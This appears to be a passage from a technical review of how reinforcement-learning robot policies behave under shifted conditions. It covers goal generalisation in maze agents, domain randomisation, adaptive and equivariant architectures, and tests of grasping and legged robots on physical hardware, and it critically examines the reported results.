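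Each object appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs, so most of the tests have no right answer for an agent trained to reach red crosses. They measure what the agent generalises to rather than how often it goes wrong. The choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

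#### Predicting choices from training history

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, predicts these choices from a description of the training alone. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the network with a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object's value to the agent is

v = φ · S w,

where φ marks the object's colour and shape with ones and everything else with zeros. The matrix S determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. The probability p that the agent reaches the object, when it is the only one in the maze, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

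The method then simulates training by repeatedly adjusting w to increase

J = p + τ h(p).

Here h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest at p = 0.5, so the second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The adjustments end when v reaches 1/τ. They change w only along Sᵀφ, so training on one object also changes the values of others, especially those that share its features. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value for w, 57 numbers in total, to the choices of all 298 agents.

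The fitted τ is 0.698, so training raises the value of the goal object to about 1.43. For an agent trained on a red cross, the fitted value is about 0.57 for a blue cross and −1.34 for a red ring. If the maze contains both, the predicted probabilities are proportional to e^0.57 for the cross, e^−1.34 for the ring and 1 for reaching neither. The agent should reach the blue cross first about 58 per cent of the time, the red ring 9 per cent, and neither 33 per cent.

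A second training stage starts from the w learned in the first. If the red-cross agent now trains on blue crosses, their value has to rise only from 0.57 to 1.43. In an untrained agent it would have to rise from about −1.19, three times as far. The existing preference for crosses already supplies much of the value needed, so the agent develops a weaker preference for blue. Brown and Young found the same pattern in the real agents. When two stages shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new one stayed weak.

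#### How well it works, and how far it is from robots

The method predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7 per cent of pairs, or 79.0 per cent after Brown and Young removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training stage was correct in 77.3 and 71.7 per cent of pairs, respectively. In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the method to agents with one training stage and used it on agents with two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices was 0.185 (0 would be perfect), compared with 0.264 for the version that used only the last stage and 0.378 for predicting equal probabilities for all outcomes.

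Knowing the order of the stages mattered much less than knowing all of them. On the full set of agents, ignoring the order raised the error only from 0.151 to 0.153. A list of everything a finished policy was trained on would therefore help predict what it will pursue, even without the order.

These agents are much simpler than robots. They see an 8 × 8 grid from above and move one square at a time, without momentum, contact forces or sensor noise. Every object combines one colour and one shape, and Brown and Young knew the full list of both. To use the method on a robot arm, a developer would first have to decide which features of a scene could become goals, and would then need many trained policies to fit the numbers. Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one training run for each history. Their results are good evidence that early training can have lasting, predictable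 effects on a policy's goals, but the fitted numbers apply only to their mazes.

### Dynamics outside the training range

Sonar and colleagues also trained a simulated hook to open doors with a hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, then tested it at frictions between 1.1 and 1.5. PPO policies succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time at 1.1 and 78.2 per cent at 1.5. In three of five training runs, PPO produced a policy that moved the door with the outside of the hook, which works well enough when the hinge turns easily. The averaging method produced a proper hooking motion in all five runs.

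The success rate of the averaging method also fell by 18 points over the same range of friction, from 99.0 to 81.0 per cent, even though that method used the hooking motion. Poor technique alone therefore does not explain the failures at high friction.

The same change can affect two robots very differently. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies for four standard simulated robots with SAC, a model-free algorithm, while randomising mass, joint damping, friction and motor strength. They then moved mass or damping outside the training conditions. Doubling the mass cut the reward of the one-legged Hopper by 73 per cent, but that of HalfCheetah, a running robot, by only 36 per cent. Halving the mass cut Hopper's reward by 74 per cent and HalfCheetah's by only 7 per cent.

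For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, reducing damping to 0.3 times its normal value or raising it to 2.2 times changed the reward by about 1 per cent. The reported tests changed mass on two of the robots and damping on the other two, so this result doesn't show that damping matters less than mass.

#### Ice on the road

In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026), Gu, Chitta and colleagues tested driving policies on a simulated 2.765-kilometre racetrack. Training in the detailed driving simulator was too slow, so they recorded eight hours of driving in it, fitted fast models to the recordings and trained the policies in those models with PPO. The training was model-free because the models only supplied experience for PPO to learn from.

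Policies trained without ice completed the track on dry asphalt. When Gu and colleagues added seven patches of ice, one such policy lost control after an average of 29.6 per cent of the distance. The next table compares policies trained in two other models. One model adds a learned correction to equations of vehicle physics, and the other is a Transformer, a general-purpose network for predicting sequences. Each figure is the average of ten runs on the icy track.

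| Training conditions | Distance covered, physics-based model | Distance covered, Transformer model |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt only | 40.4% | 19.0% |
| Asphalt and ice, policy not told which | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Asphalt and ice, policy told which | 28.8% | 53.5% |

Experience of ice helped in both models. More surprisingly, giving the policy a label for the surface, asphalt or ice, made it worse in the physics-based model. The policy with the label lost control after about 0.8 kilometres, while the one without it lasted about 2.3 kilometres. In the Transformer model, the difference is small enough to be chance, so only one of the two comparisons supports the finding that the label hurts.

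Gu and colleagues suggest that a policy given the label tends to learn how the training model behaves on ice, which isn't quite how the detailed simulator behaves. Without the label, the policy has to respond to sideways speed and turning rate, which reveal the actual slip. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the much smaller gap with the Transformer model, which is also imperfect.

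### What wider randomisation gains and costs

Adding ice to the training is a simple form of domain randomisation. *Environment Probing Interaction Policies* (Zhou, Pinto and Gupta, 2019) measured the effect of randomisation by varying eight parameters of Hopper: the mass of four body parts, the damping of three joints and ground friction. In test environments with new parameter values, a policy trained in one fixed environment earned an average reward of 414. A policy trained with randomisation earned 1,025, and one that also received the true parameter values earned 1,474.

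Randomisation more than doubled the reward but left the policy 30 per cent below what was possible with full knowledge. Without memory, the policy had to compromise between environments that look alike. Many of the test values also lay between training values. In Zhou and colleagues' example, training used masses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and testing used 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Only 5.5 is outside the training range.

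Randomising more widely doesn't always help. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe under all of them, and so move cautiously even on a normal robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three widths of randomisation for a walking humanoid. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.201 with intermediate ones and 0.265 with wide ones. Accuracy in sideways speed and turning was about the same for all three widths.

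The narrow ranges gave the largest error under normal conditions, whereas caution alone should have made their error the smallest. The test may have differed slightly from the centre of the training ranges, which would have put a narrowly trained policy in unfamiliar conditions. The best width has to be found by experiment, and the result for one humanoid doesn't transfer to another robot.

A wide training range can also contain conditions in which the policy does badly. Xu and colleagues' randomised Hopper policy scored 3,011 at normal mass, but averaged 1,767 over five parameter settings drawn from within its training range, with a standard deviation of 1,183. The textbook recommends measuring the robot's dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomising over what remains uncertain.

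### Policies that identify their conditions

Zhou and colleagues argue that a policy should identify its environment and exploit it, rather than settle for behaviour that is acceptable everywhere. In their method, a separate probing policy first takes ten actions. Its training reward depends on how much the record of those actions helps a network predict what happens next. Another network compresses the record into a few numbers, which the task policy receives as extra input.

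On Hopper this raised the reward from 1,025 to 1,303. In a task where a robot arm hits an object towards a target, the object stopped an average of 0.16 metres from the target, compared with 0.30 metres for the randomised policy and 0.13 metres for the policy that knew the true parameters. These results depend on returning the robot to its starting position after the probe. Without the reset, Hopper still earned 1,193, but the arm did no better than with the randomised policy.

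The more obvious approach is to estimate mass, damping and friction directly and give the estimates to the policy. That worked when two Hopper parameters varied, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁵. When eight varied, the error was about a thousand times larger, and the reward was 1,033, almost the same as for the randomised policy. Simply giving the policy a memory, as Peng and colleagues did, produced a reward of 917, so training may not teach a policy to adapt even when its memory makes that possible.

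Xu and colleagues compared newer versions of these ideas. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) first trains a policy that receives a compressed code of the true parameters. It then trains a network to estimate that code from recent movements, for use after deployment. Their own method, LDG, trains a network to give movements similar codes if they were recorded under the same dynamics and different codes if they were not. It never gives parameter values to the policy. The table shows the average reward over five training runs.

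| Test | Randomisation only | RMA, true parameters | RMA, estimated code | LDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, normal mass | 3,011 | 2,545 | 3,102 | 3,434 |
| Hopper, half mass | 778 | 625 | 3,092 | 3,154 |
| Hopper, double mass | 809 | 2,747 | 563 | 1,349 |
| HalfCheetah, normal mass | 5,753 | 9,589 | 9,281 | 8,022 |
| HalfCheetah, double mass | 3,705 | 5,676 | 5,615 | 5,284 |
| Ant, normal damping | 3,909 | 3,182 | 1,033 | 4,804 |
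| Hopper, joint failure | 182 | 149 | 394 | 596 |
| Walker2d, joint failure | 739 | 364 | 292 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah, joint failure | 1,593 | 2,913 | 2,862 | 2,071 |
| Ant, joint failure | 1,533 | −7 | 72 | 1,003 |

Adaptation can increase reward substantially. With normal mass, reward on HalfCheetah was about two-thirds higher with RMA than with randomisation alone. Adaptation can also reduce reward when nothing has changed. On the four-legged Ant, RMA with an estimated code achieved about a quarter of the reward of randomisation alone.

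Oddly, on Hopper, RMA with true parameters coped with double mass but not half mass, while RMA with an estimated code coped with half mass but not double. Xu and colleagues suggest that recent movements contain information that a fixed mass value does not, such as whether a foot is slipping. This might explain why the estimated code sometimes does better, but not why it fails at double mass. The table has no measure of spread, and in their tests within the training range, the Hopper scores of both versions of RMA varied by more than 1,000 points between parameter settings. A single row is therefore weak evidence for ranking the methods.

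In the joint-failure tests, Xu and colleagues disabled one motor after 200 steps and counted only the reward earned afterwards. They argue that RMA fails here because no combination of mass, friction and damping corresponds to a broken joint. The results for Ant fit that argument, but on HalfCheetah both versions of RMA beat LDG. LDG did better than randomisation alone on three of the four bodies.

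LDG has an advantage when an unfamiliar change has effects similar to those of a familiar one. After training with varied mass and fixed damping, its network still arranged new damping values in order, probably because extra mass and extra damping both resist motion. This failed when the variations in training had much weaker effects than the new one.

A policy can handle a sudden change without adapting. Gu and colleagues' best policy on ice had no memory and made no estimate of the surface. It didn't need an estimate because the current observation included the car's sideways speed. An estimate of hidden conditions is more useful when the robot can't sense their effects in time to react.

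### Combinations and missing physics

If a simulator has eight parameters with five values each, an engineer who varies one parameter at a time and leaves the rest at their defaults tests only 33 of the 390,625 combinations.

Tests that change one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when several conditions change together. Suppose a gripper presses on an object from both sides with a force of 20 newtons, the friction coefficient is 0.5, and the object has a mass of 1 kilogram. Friction can support 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20 newtons, and the object needs 9.8. If the friction coefficient halves, the grip can still support 10 newtons, which is enough. If the mass doubles instead, the object needs 19.6 newtons, which is still less than 20. If both change, the grip can support only 10 of the 19.6 newtons needed, and the object falls.

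Gu and colleagues found that the effect of removing measurements depended on the model in which a policy was trained. When they gave the policies only the car's overall speed, without its sideways speed and turning rate, the average distance from the intended line on dry asphalt rose from 0.09 to 0.50 metres for a policy trained in a Transformer model, but only from 0.09 to 0.10 metres for one trained in a physics-based model. An engineer who tested only one of these policies would have concluded either that the missing measurements were essential or that they hardly mattered.

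A simulated change is also only as realistic as the simulator. Xu and colleagues simulated joint failure by setting a motor's command to zero, which leaves the joint free to move. A real joint might jam instead, and a policy that copes with a loose joint may not cope with a jammed one.

Some simulator errors are harder to notice because training has adapted the policy to them. In Gu and colleagues' tests on dry asphalt, the Transformer model predicted the car's position better than the physics-based model did, with an error of 0.21 metres after ten steps compared with 0.33 metres. Yet in the detailed simulator, the policy trained in the Transformer model made steering changes more than four times as large. Gu and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to exploit small flaws in the model. Changing one factor inside that model would not reveal the problem, because the flaws would be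 there before and after the change.

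## Comparing policies with and without built-in structure

The experiments so far mostly changed the simulated world, but an engineer can also change the network. If two policies learn the same task with the same algorithm and amount of experience, and only one has a certain structure built in, a reliable difference between them under shifted conditions comes from that structure. The networks should have similar numbers of parameters, because a larger network may do better regardless of its structure. The engineer should also train several copies of each, because copies that differ only in their random seed can behave quite differently.

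### Left and right

Most legged robots are built symmetrically. Let g stand for the operation of mirroring left and right. A policy π is *equivariant* under g if

π(gs) = g π(s)

for every state s, so that mirroring the situation mirrors the action.

For a four-legged robot, g swaps the readings of the left and right legs and reverses the sign of sideways speed, roll and turning rate. Forward speed and pitch stay the same. When applied to actions, g swaps the commands for the left and right legs. Suppose a push moves the robot to its left at 0.2 metres per second, and the policy sets the left front knee to 50 degrees and the right front knee to 40. In the mirrored situation, an equivariant policy must set the left knee to 40 and the right to 50, while an ordinary policy might choose 45 and 48.

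A designer can guarantee equivariance by sharing parameters. Take a network layer with one input and one output per side:

left output = a × left input + b × right input,

right output = a × right input + b × left input.

Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs for any values of a and b. The same is true of a stack of such layers, so the equation holds before training and after every update.

The alternative is to train an ordinary network on every recorded step plus a mirrored copy of it, which pushes the network towards mirrored actions in mirrored states. The resulting symmetry is only approximate, and it is not guaranteed in states that training did not cover. This is a borderline case of an acquired bias, because the designer wanted the symmetry but the policy has only as much of it as training produced.

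The constraint is harmless if the task is symmetric, because at least one optimal policy then satisfies it, as Su, Huang and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024). A task is symmetric if mirrored actions in mirrored states have mirrored results, with the same probabilities and rewards, and mirrored starting states are equally likely.

Built-in symmetry causes a problem when a robot's state is its own mirror image. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) describes a humanoid that stands perfectly symmetrically and has to take its first step. Mirroring this state changes nothing, so the equation requires the left and right commands to be equal. The robot can jump with both legs, but it can't lift one foot until an outside disturbance breaks the symmetry. Su and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a clock signal to the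 state. Mirroring shifts the clock, so the state never equals its mirror image.

### Symmetric policies on legged robots

Su and colleagues compared three versions of PPO on two four-legged robots: an ordinary network, an ordinary network with mirrored data, and an equivariant network. They trained three copies of each. In the most informative of their four tasks, the robot stands on its hind legs, pushes a door open and walks through. Some doors open to the left and others to the right, and the policy receives the direction as an input. They trained policies on one kind of door or both, then tested every policy on both kinds. They also tested with the robot's starting posture rotated by up to 15 degrees about each axis, which they had not done in training.

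| Policy | Doors in training | Success, usual starts | Success, rotated starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | one kind | 43.4 ± 1.7% | 27.5 ± 2.3% |
| Ordinary | both | 61.2 ± 7.6% | 43.0 ± 2.2% |
| Mirrored data | one kind | 54.4 ± 32.6% | 38.2 ± 19.2% |
| Mirrored data | both | 50.2 ± 36.5% | 36.5 ± 26.0% |
| Equivariant | one kind | 65.7 ± 23.2% | 44.2 ± 9.4% |
| Equivariant | both | 59.9 ± 17.4% | 38.6 ± 15.5% |

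The ordinary policy that trained on one kind of door succeeded almost only on that kind, so its average of 43.4 per cent reflects about 87 per cent on familiar doors and roughly zero on the others. The equivariant policy also trained on only one kind, but it did almost equally well on both. A door that opens the other way is a shifted condition, and the equivariant policy's built-in assumption covers exactly that shift.

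Beyond that shift, the benefit is hard to see. Su and colleagues report that the equivariant policy beat the ordinary one by 4.47 percentage points, but this compares an equivariant policy trained on one kind of door with an ordinary policy trained on both. When both policies trained on both kinds, the ordinary one was 1.3 points ahead, and 4.4 points ahead from rotated starts. Neither difference is strong evidence with only three copies, because success rates can vary widely between copies. The reported mean, maximum and spread imply that the three equivariant copies trained on one kind of door succeeded about 42, 67 and 88 per cent of the time.

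Oddly, the equivariant policy had a lower average after training on more kinds of door. Su and colleagues attribute this to domain randomisation, which breaks the symmetry by giving the left and right joints different friction and motor settings. I'm not sure that's enough to explain the result.

If the simulator draws the left and right settings from the same distribution, a robot and its mirror image are equally likely, so the task is still symmetric on average. The drop is also well within the spread between copies, so it may be due to chance.

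On the physical robots, the ordinary policies fell over. The equivariant policy opened both kinds of door after training only on right-handed ones. In a second task, turning 90 degrees on two legs, the policy trained on mirrored data did best, succeeding in 9 of 10 trials. Su and colleagues describe the equivariant policy as less robust in this task but give no success count for it. They think a real robot's uneven mass and unequal motors matter more here because the task depends almost entirely on the symmetry of the body.

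A later study, *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used the 27-joint Unitree G1 humanoid. It compared an equivariant policy with an ordinary one and with one penalized during training for asymmetric actions.

| Simulated G1 | Ordinary | Asymmetry penalty | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in following commanded velocity (cm/s) | 16.43 | 13.91 | 9.85 |
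| Difference between an action and its mirrored counterpart (radians) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0 |

The penalty method's error is uncertain because Nie and colleagues also report it as 12.19. The ordinary policy took steps of 0.13 metres with one foot and 0.25 metres with the other. The policy trained with the penalty tended to drift left.

These figures come from ordinary operation in the simulator, so they show that symmetry improved the gait but not that it widened the range of conditions in which the policy works. Nie and colleagues also ran the equivariant policy on a real G1 over grass, sand, stones and slopes. They report better tracking than the baselines but give no trial counts.

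### Passing information along the body

Shin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Articulated-Body Dynamics Network*, build in an assumption about how a robot's parts affect one another's motion, rather than about the symmetry of its shape. Their network, ABD-Net, borrows its structure from the Articulated Body Algorithm, a standard method for calculating how a jointed robot accelerates under given forces. The algorithm treats the robot as a tree with the torso at the root. It works inwards from the hands and feet, calculating each part's inertia, including the effect of everything attached beyond it.

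A jointed part adds only some of its inertia to the part it is attached to. Suppose a 2-kilogram block slides without friction along a rail on a 5-kilogram cart. Pushing the cart along the rail moves only the cart's 5 kilograms, because the block stays behind, while pushing it across the rail moves all 7. The algorithm removes the block's inertia in the direction that the joint leaves free and adds the rest to the cart.

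ABD-Net follows the same order with learned numbers in place of physical ones:

1. For each body part i, a learned layer converts the robot's observation into a list of numbers zᵢ.
2. Starting at the tips, the network calculates vᵢ = softplus(zᵢ + Bᵢ) + mᵢ. Bᵢ is learned, mᵢ is the sum of the contributions from the parts attached beyond i, and the softplus function keeps the first term positive, as inertia is.
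3. Each part j passes vⱼ − vⱼ ⊙ (WⱼWⱼᵀvⱼ) to its parent, where Wⱼ is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
4. The command for each joint comes from the list belonging to the part on the torso side of that joint.

In the third step of the cart example, if the block has v = (2, 2) and W is the column (1/√2, 0), the block passes (0, 2) to the cart. Adding this to the cart's own (5, 5) gives (5, 7). During training, an extra penalty keeps each W close to the form for which this shortcut matches the original algorithm.

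Shin and colleagues compared ABD-Net with five other networks. They trained each network with PPO on five seeds, and each had about 91,000 to 95,000 parameters. SWAT, the strongest of those five overall, is a Transformer that receives information about the body's layout. The graph network passes information in both directions between neighbouring body parts, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network with no built-in information about the body. After training, the researchers multiplied the torso's mass by 1.5 to 2 on three robots and by 1.1 to 1.5 on the humanoid T1. The table shows the percentage of its normal score that each policy kept. A dash means training failed.

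| Network | Humanoid | Hopper | Go2 (four legs) | T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABD-Net | 91.1 | 62.4 | 82.4 | 81.1 |
| ABD-Net without the constraint on W | 59.8 | 56.3 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
| SWAT | 88.9 | 29.7 | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| Graph network | 54.9 | – | 82.9 | 69.9 |
| MLP | 78.4 | 55.4 | 66.5 | – |

ABD-Net has a clear lead on the Hopper and T1, but only a small lead over SWAT on the Humanoid. On Go2, three networks are practically level. Shin and colleagues write that ABD-Net kept the most performance on every robot, but their Go2 figures contradict this, and elsewhere they give 96.2 for the same Go2 entry. Their error margins, mostly 1 to 3 points, come from 500 test episodes and don't measure how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained.

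The second row is the best evidence that the structure matters. Shin and colleagues replaced WWᵀ with an unrestricted matrix and dropped the penalty. On most tasks the altered network learned about as well as the original, but its performance fell far more when the torso became heavier. It also did worse than the ordinary graph network on Go2 and T1, so passing information inwards is not enough by itself.

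Adding mass to the torso tests this design rather indirectly. The torso is the root of the tree, so in the original algorithm its extra mass enters only at the last step and doesn't change what the limbs pass inwards. A heavier foot would be a more direct test. Shin and colleagues did not vary friction in these tests. They also ran ABD-Net on a real Go2 and G1, but did not run the other networks on those robots for comparison.

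### Multiplying observations

Many quantities in the physics of a moving robot are products. Mechanical power is torque times speed, and the forces that one swinging joint exerts on another depend on products of joint velocities. An MLP can approximate a product, but only by combining sums and simple curves. *PRISM* (Lee and Yu, 2026) makes products directly available.

The first layer of an MLP calculates A₁(x) = W₁x + b₁ from the observation x. PRISM calculates a second such list, A₂(x), with its own weights, and replaces the first layer's output with

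A₁ + s (A₁ ⊙ A₂).

The rest of the network stays the same. Suppose one entry of A₁ has come to represent hip velocity and the matching entry of A₂ knee velocity, and s is 0.5. With velocities of 2 and 3, the output is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. If both velocities double, the first term doubles from 2 to 4, and the product term quadruples from 3 to 12. Further layers can multiply the result again to form higher powers, though Lee and Yu mostly use a single multiplication.

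PRISM learns during training which observations to multiply. If s is zero, it becomes an ordinary MLP, so the design makes products easy to learn without requiring them. An equivariant network is much stricter, because no setting of its parameters can break the symmetry.

Lee and Yu measured how often a simulated humanoid stayed up for the whole episode:

| Test | Parameters | Trained copies of each | PRISM | MLP |
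|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, 24 seconds, no added shift | matched, 1.321 million | 5 | 92.5% | 52.3% |
| Flat ground, 60 seconds, shifted | matched, 1.321 million | 1 | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Rough ground, 20 seconds, shifted | not matched | 1 | 87.1% | 80.0% |

The first row is strong evidence that the structure helps in ordinary operation. A smaller MLP with 0.926 million parameters survived 51.0 per cent of the time, so the larger MLP's extra parameters made almost no difference.

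The shifted tests average results over six conditions outside the training range, two each for friction, body mass and payload. On flat ground, for example, training used backpacks of up to 2.4 kilograms, and the test used 3.6 and 4.8. These results are less certain than those of the five-copy test because they come from only one trained copy of each network. In the five-copy test, the standard deviation between copies of these networks was 2 to 3 points. If the variation is similar here, a 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but a 7-point gap might be. PRISM also had an advantage in size on rough ground, where the layer dimensions imply that it had about 77,000 more parameters than the MLP policy's roughly 315,000.

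The choice of friction values also affects what the averages show. On flat ground, the two untrained values, 1.5 and 1.8, were both high, so that average doesn't measure performance on floors more slippery than those in training. On rough ground, Lee and Yu included a friction of 0.2, just below the training range, but left a test at 0.1 out of the average.

A policy can score better under shifted conditions and still be no less sensitive to the shift. Lee and Yu also added PRISM to BFM-Zero, a system that learns to reproduce recorded human movements by unsupervised reinforcement learning. When friction fell to 0.2, the tracking error rose from 1.050 to 1.548 with PRISM and from 1.104 to 1.582 without it. The error was lower with PRISM in both conditions, but it grew slightly more. This test also used one trained copy of each version. Lee and Yu's only physical robot, a small arm, ran policies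 trained by imitation, so its results aren't evidence about reinforcement learning.

### When the built-in assumption is wrong

Suppose a four-legged robot's left front motor delivers only 60 per cent of the torque that the policy commands, and each front leg needs 10 newton-metres to hold the body level. The policy should then command 16.7 newton-metres on the left and 10 on the right. In a symmetric stance, however, an equivariant policy has to send both legs the same command. If it sends 12.5, the left leg gets 7.5 and the right leg gets 12.5, so the robot starts to lean. The policy can react to the lean, but its reactions to leaning left and leaning right must be mirror images, and a robot with one weak leg needs reactions that differ between the two sides.

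Giving the policy the strength of each motor as an extra input would remove the conflict. Mirroring the state would then move the weakness to the other leg, so the equation would again compare two robots that are mirror images. But someone would have to measure the weakness, or the policy would have to infer it from recent movements.

Neither Su and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues tested a robot with a damaged leg, so for legged robots this remains an untested argument. The clearest measured harm comes from a toy task in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024). A simulated car moves along a line to find a flag, and a region at the centre of the line gives information about the flag's position. Moving that region off-centre breaks the symmetry. The equivariant agent still succeeded more often than the ordinary one when the region was offset by 5, but less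 often when it was offset by 10 in either direction. A slightly wrong symmetry assumption can therefore still help, because the benefit of faster learning can outweigh the error it introduces.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) explain in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* how a fault in one place can affect behaviour elsewhere. If an obstacle always blocks a step to the right, while the mirrored step to the left always succeeds, a learner that assumes symmetry has to treat the two steps alike, as if each succeeded half the time. It therefore overvalues the step to the right and undervalues the step to the left. Since the value of a state depends on the states that can follow it, the error spreads to every state from which the robot might reach the obstacle.

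Chang and colleagues bound the error. Let ε_R be the difference between the true reward and its symmetric average for a given state and action, and let ε_P be the corresponding difference in the probabilities of the next state. One step of learning then introduces an error of at most

δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P,

where γ is the weight that the learner gives to a reward one step later and V_max is the largest possible total reward. The final error in any value is at most the largest δ divided by 1 − γ.

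With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. If ε_P is 0.01 in a single state and ε_R is zero, δ is 1.98 and the bound is 198. But all values lie between −100 and 100, so no error could exceed 200. The bound shows that a local fault can have distant effects, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of their size.

Chang and colleagues assume symmetry only where it holds. During training, one network predicts the next state under the symmetry constraint and another predicts it without the constraint. Where the two predictions disagree most, the method switches to an unconstrained policy. They report better results than with strictly equivariant networks in grid worlds, locomotion and manipulation. Abreu and colleagues instead adjust the mirror operation itself during training, so that it could learn, for example, that a command of 10 on the right corresponds to 16.7 on the left.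 Both methods learn about asymmetries that are present in training, which would not include a leg that fails after the parameters are fixed.

Looser designs are harmed less when their built-in structure doesn't help. In PRISM, for example, training can reduce s towards zero if products aren't useful. However, products grow faster than their inputs, so an unusually large velocity could produce a very large feature. Lee and Yu's tests don't show this happening, but they changed the robot and the floor, not the sensor readings directly.

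### Reading a bias from the code

An engineer can confirm that a network is equivariant by reading its code, without running the robot. The code shows which parameters are shared, and this sharing makes the equivariance equation hold for every state, whatever values the parameters take in training. Nie and colleagues' equivariant policy therefore has an asymmetry of exactly zero.

A bias acquired in training does not show in the code. In the two-legged turning task, Su and colleagues trained three copies of the ordinary policy with the same code. All three learned to stand with one foot ahead of the other, two with the right foot in front and one with the left. Only watching the robots could show which foot each policy favoured. Researchers can sometimes predict an acquired bias mathematically, as they did for policy gradient in linear systems, but for networks of this size they have to look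 for it in behaviour. IV-Posterior does so by estimating from trials which conditions suit a policy.

Even when a policy has built-in structure, its code shows only part of how it will behave under shifted conditions. Built-in left-right symmetry, for example, guarantees that the policy treats left and right alike, but not that the robot's two sides are equally strong. ABD-Net kept 91 per cent of its score on a heavier Humanoid and 62 per cent on a heavier Hopper, which Shin and colleagues could learn only by adding the mass and running the policies, not by reading the code.

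## Tests on physical robots

A test on a physical robot includes all the physics a simulator might leave out. But each trial takes time, wears the machine and needs somebody to reset the scene, so most of the results below come from three to fifty trials per condition.

### A grasping arm under five changes

In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) changed the conditions around a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin. They had trained its policy with QT-Opt, a model-free algorithm, on 580,000 recorded grasp attempts and then on another 28,000 that the arm made as training continued. All of these were real grasps, so simulator error can't explain the later failures. The policy succeeded in 96 per cent of grasps on test objects it had not been trained on, and in 86 per cent on six difficult objects used in most of the later tests.

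The success rate fell from 86 per cent to 50 per cent with a checkerboard pattern on the bottom of the workspace, and to 31 per cent under the harsh light of a halogen lamp. It was 76 per cent after the researchers extended the gripper by 1 centimetre, 47 per cent after they moved it 10 centimetres sideways, and 49 per cent on transparent bottles.

Julian and colleagues looked for these failures by making each change more severe until the policy broke down. Milder versions often did no harm. Changing the workspace to another plain colour, lighting it with ordinary household lamps, or moving the gripper by up to 5 centimetres had no effect. The policy also picked up labelled drink bottles 98 per cent of the time, although it had trained on no bottles. The five figures therefore come from conditions outside the working region, for any demanding success-rate threshold, and are not the average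 effect of a change.

The policy seems to have failed on the checkerboard because it had learned to associate edges with graspable objects. The training background was always plain grey, so every edge in the image belonged to something the arm could grasp. On the checkerboard, the arm often grasped at the edges of the squares.

Each success rate comes from at least 50 grasps. If a policy's true success rate is 50 per cent, about 19 in 20 tests of 50 grasps will give a result between 36 and 64 per cent. Four of the five drops are much too large to be due to chance. The drop with the longer gripper might be due to chance, because it is only about 1.3 standard errors.

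The researchers then fine-tuned the policy, meaning they continued training it on a small amount of new data. They collected up to 800 grasps under each changed condition, at about 100 an hour, and mixed them with the original data. The table shows the success rate by number of new grasps. Its starting rates differ slightly from those above because Julian and colleagues report two sets.

| Condition | Before | 25 grasps | 100 grasps | 200 grasps | 800 grasps |
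|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 50% | 67% | 71% | 47% | 90% |
| Harsh light | 32% | 23% | 52% | 44% | 63% |
| Gripper 1 cm longer | 75% | 93% | 80% | 51% | 69% |
| Gripper 10 cm sideways | 43% | 73% | 60% | 56% | 98% |
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 46% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| No change | 86% | 98% | 84% | 78% | 89% |

After training on 800 grasps, the policy recovered fully from the checkerboard and the sideways gripper, but only partly from harsh light and transparent bottles. Networks trained from random parameters on the same 800 grasps reached at most 37 per cent, so most of the policy's performance still came from its earlier training.

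These results are noisy, because success in the last row ranged from 78 to 98 per cent even though the task had not changed. Julian and colleagues' headline gain for the longer gripper, from 75 to 93 per cent, uses the best of six fine-tuned policies, and the one fine-tuned with 800 grasps did worse than the original. They also tested each fine-tuned policy only on its new condition. A policy fine-tuned on a checkerboard surface may have become worse on a plain one, so someone would have to measure its working region again.

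In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to keep updating a policy shared by a fleet of 16 two-armed robots, learning from the robots' experience. They report an average success rate of 95 per cent over eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. Because the policy's parameters keep changing, the result is not evidence of how a policy with fixed parameters would perform.

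### Payload, terrain and objects

Newer tests on legged robots show failures as severe as those of the grasping arm. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a walking policy for a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms. In simulation, they varied the payload from −1 to 3 kilograms and friction from 0.4 to 1.2. On the physical robot, the policy failed all five trials with 15 kilograms on the torso and all five on an oil-coated plastic sheet.

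The researchers then recorded about 30 minutes of movement in each condition, using 20 policies to get varied data. They fitted a learned model to the recordings and continued training the policy in that model. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil.

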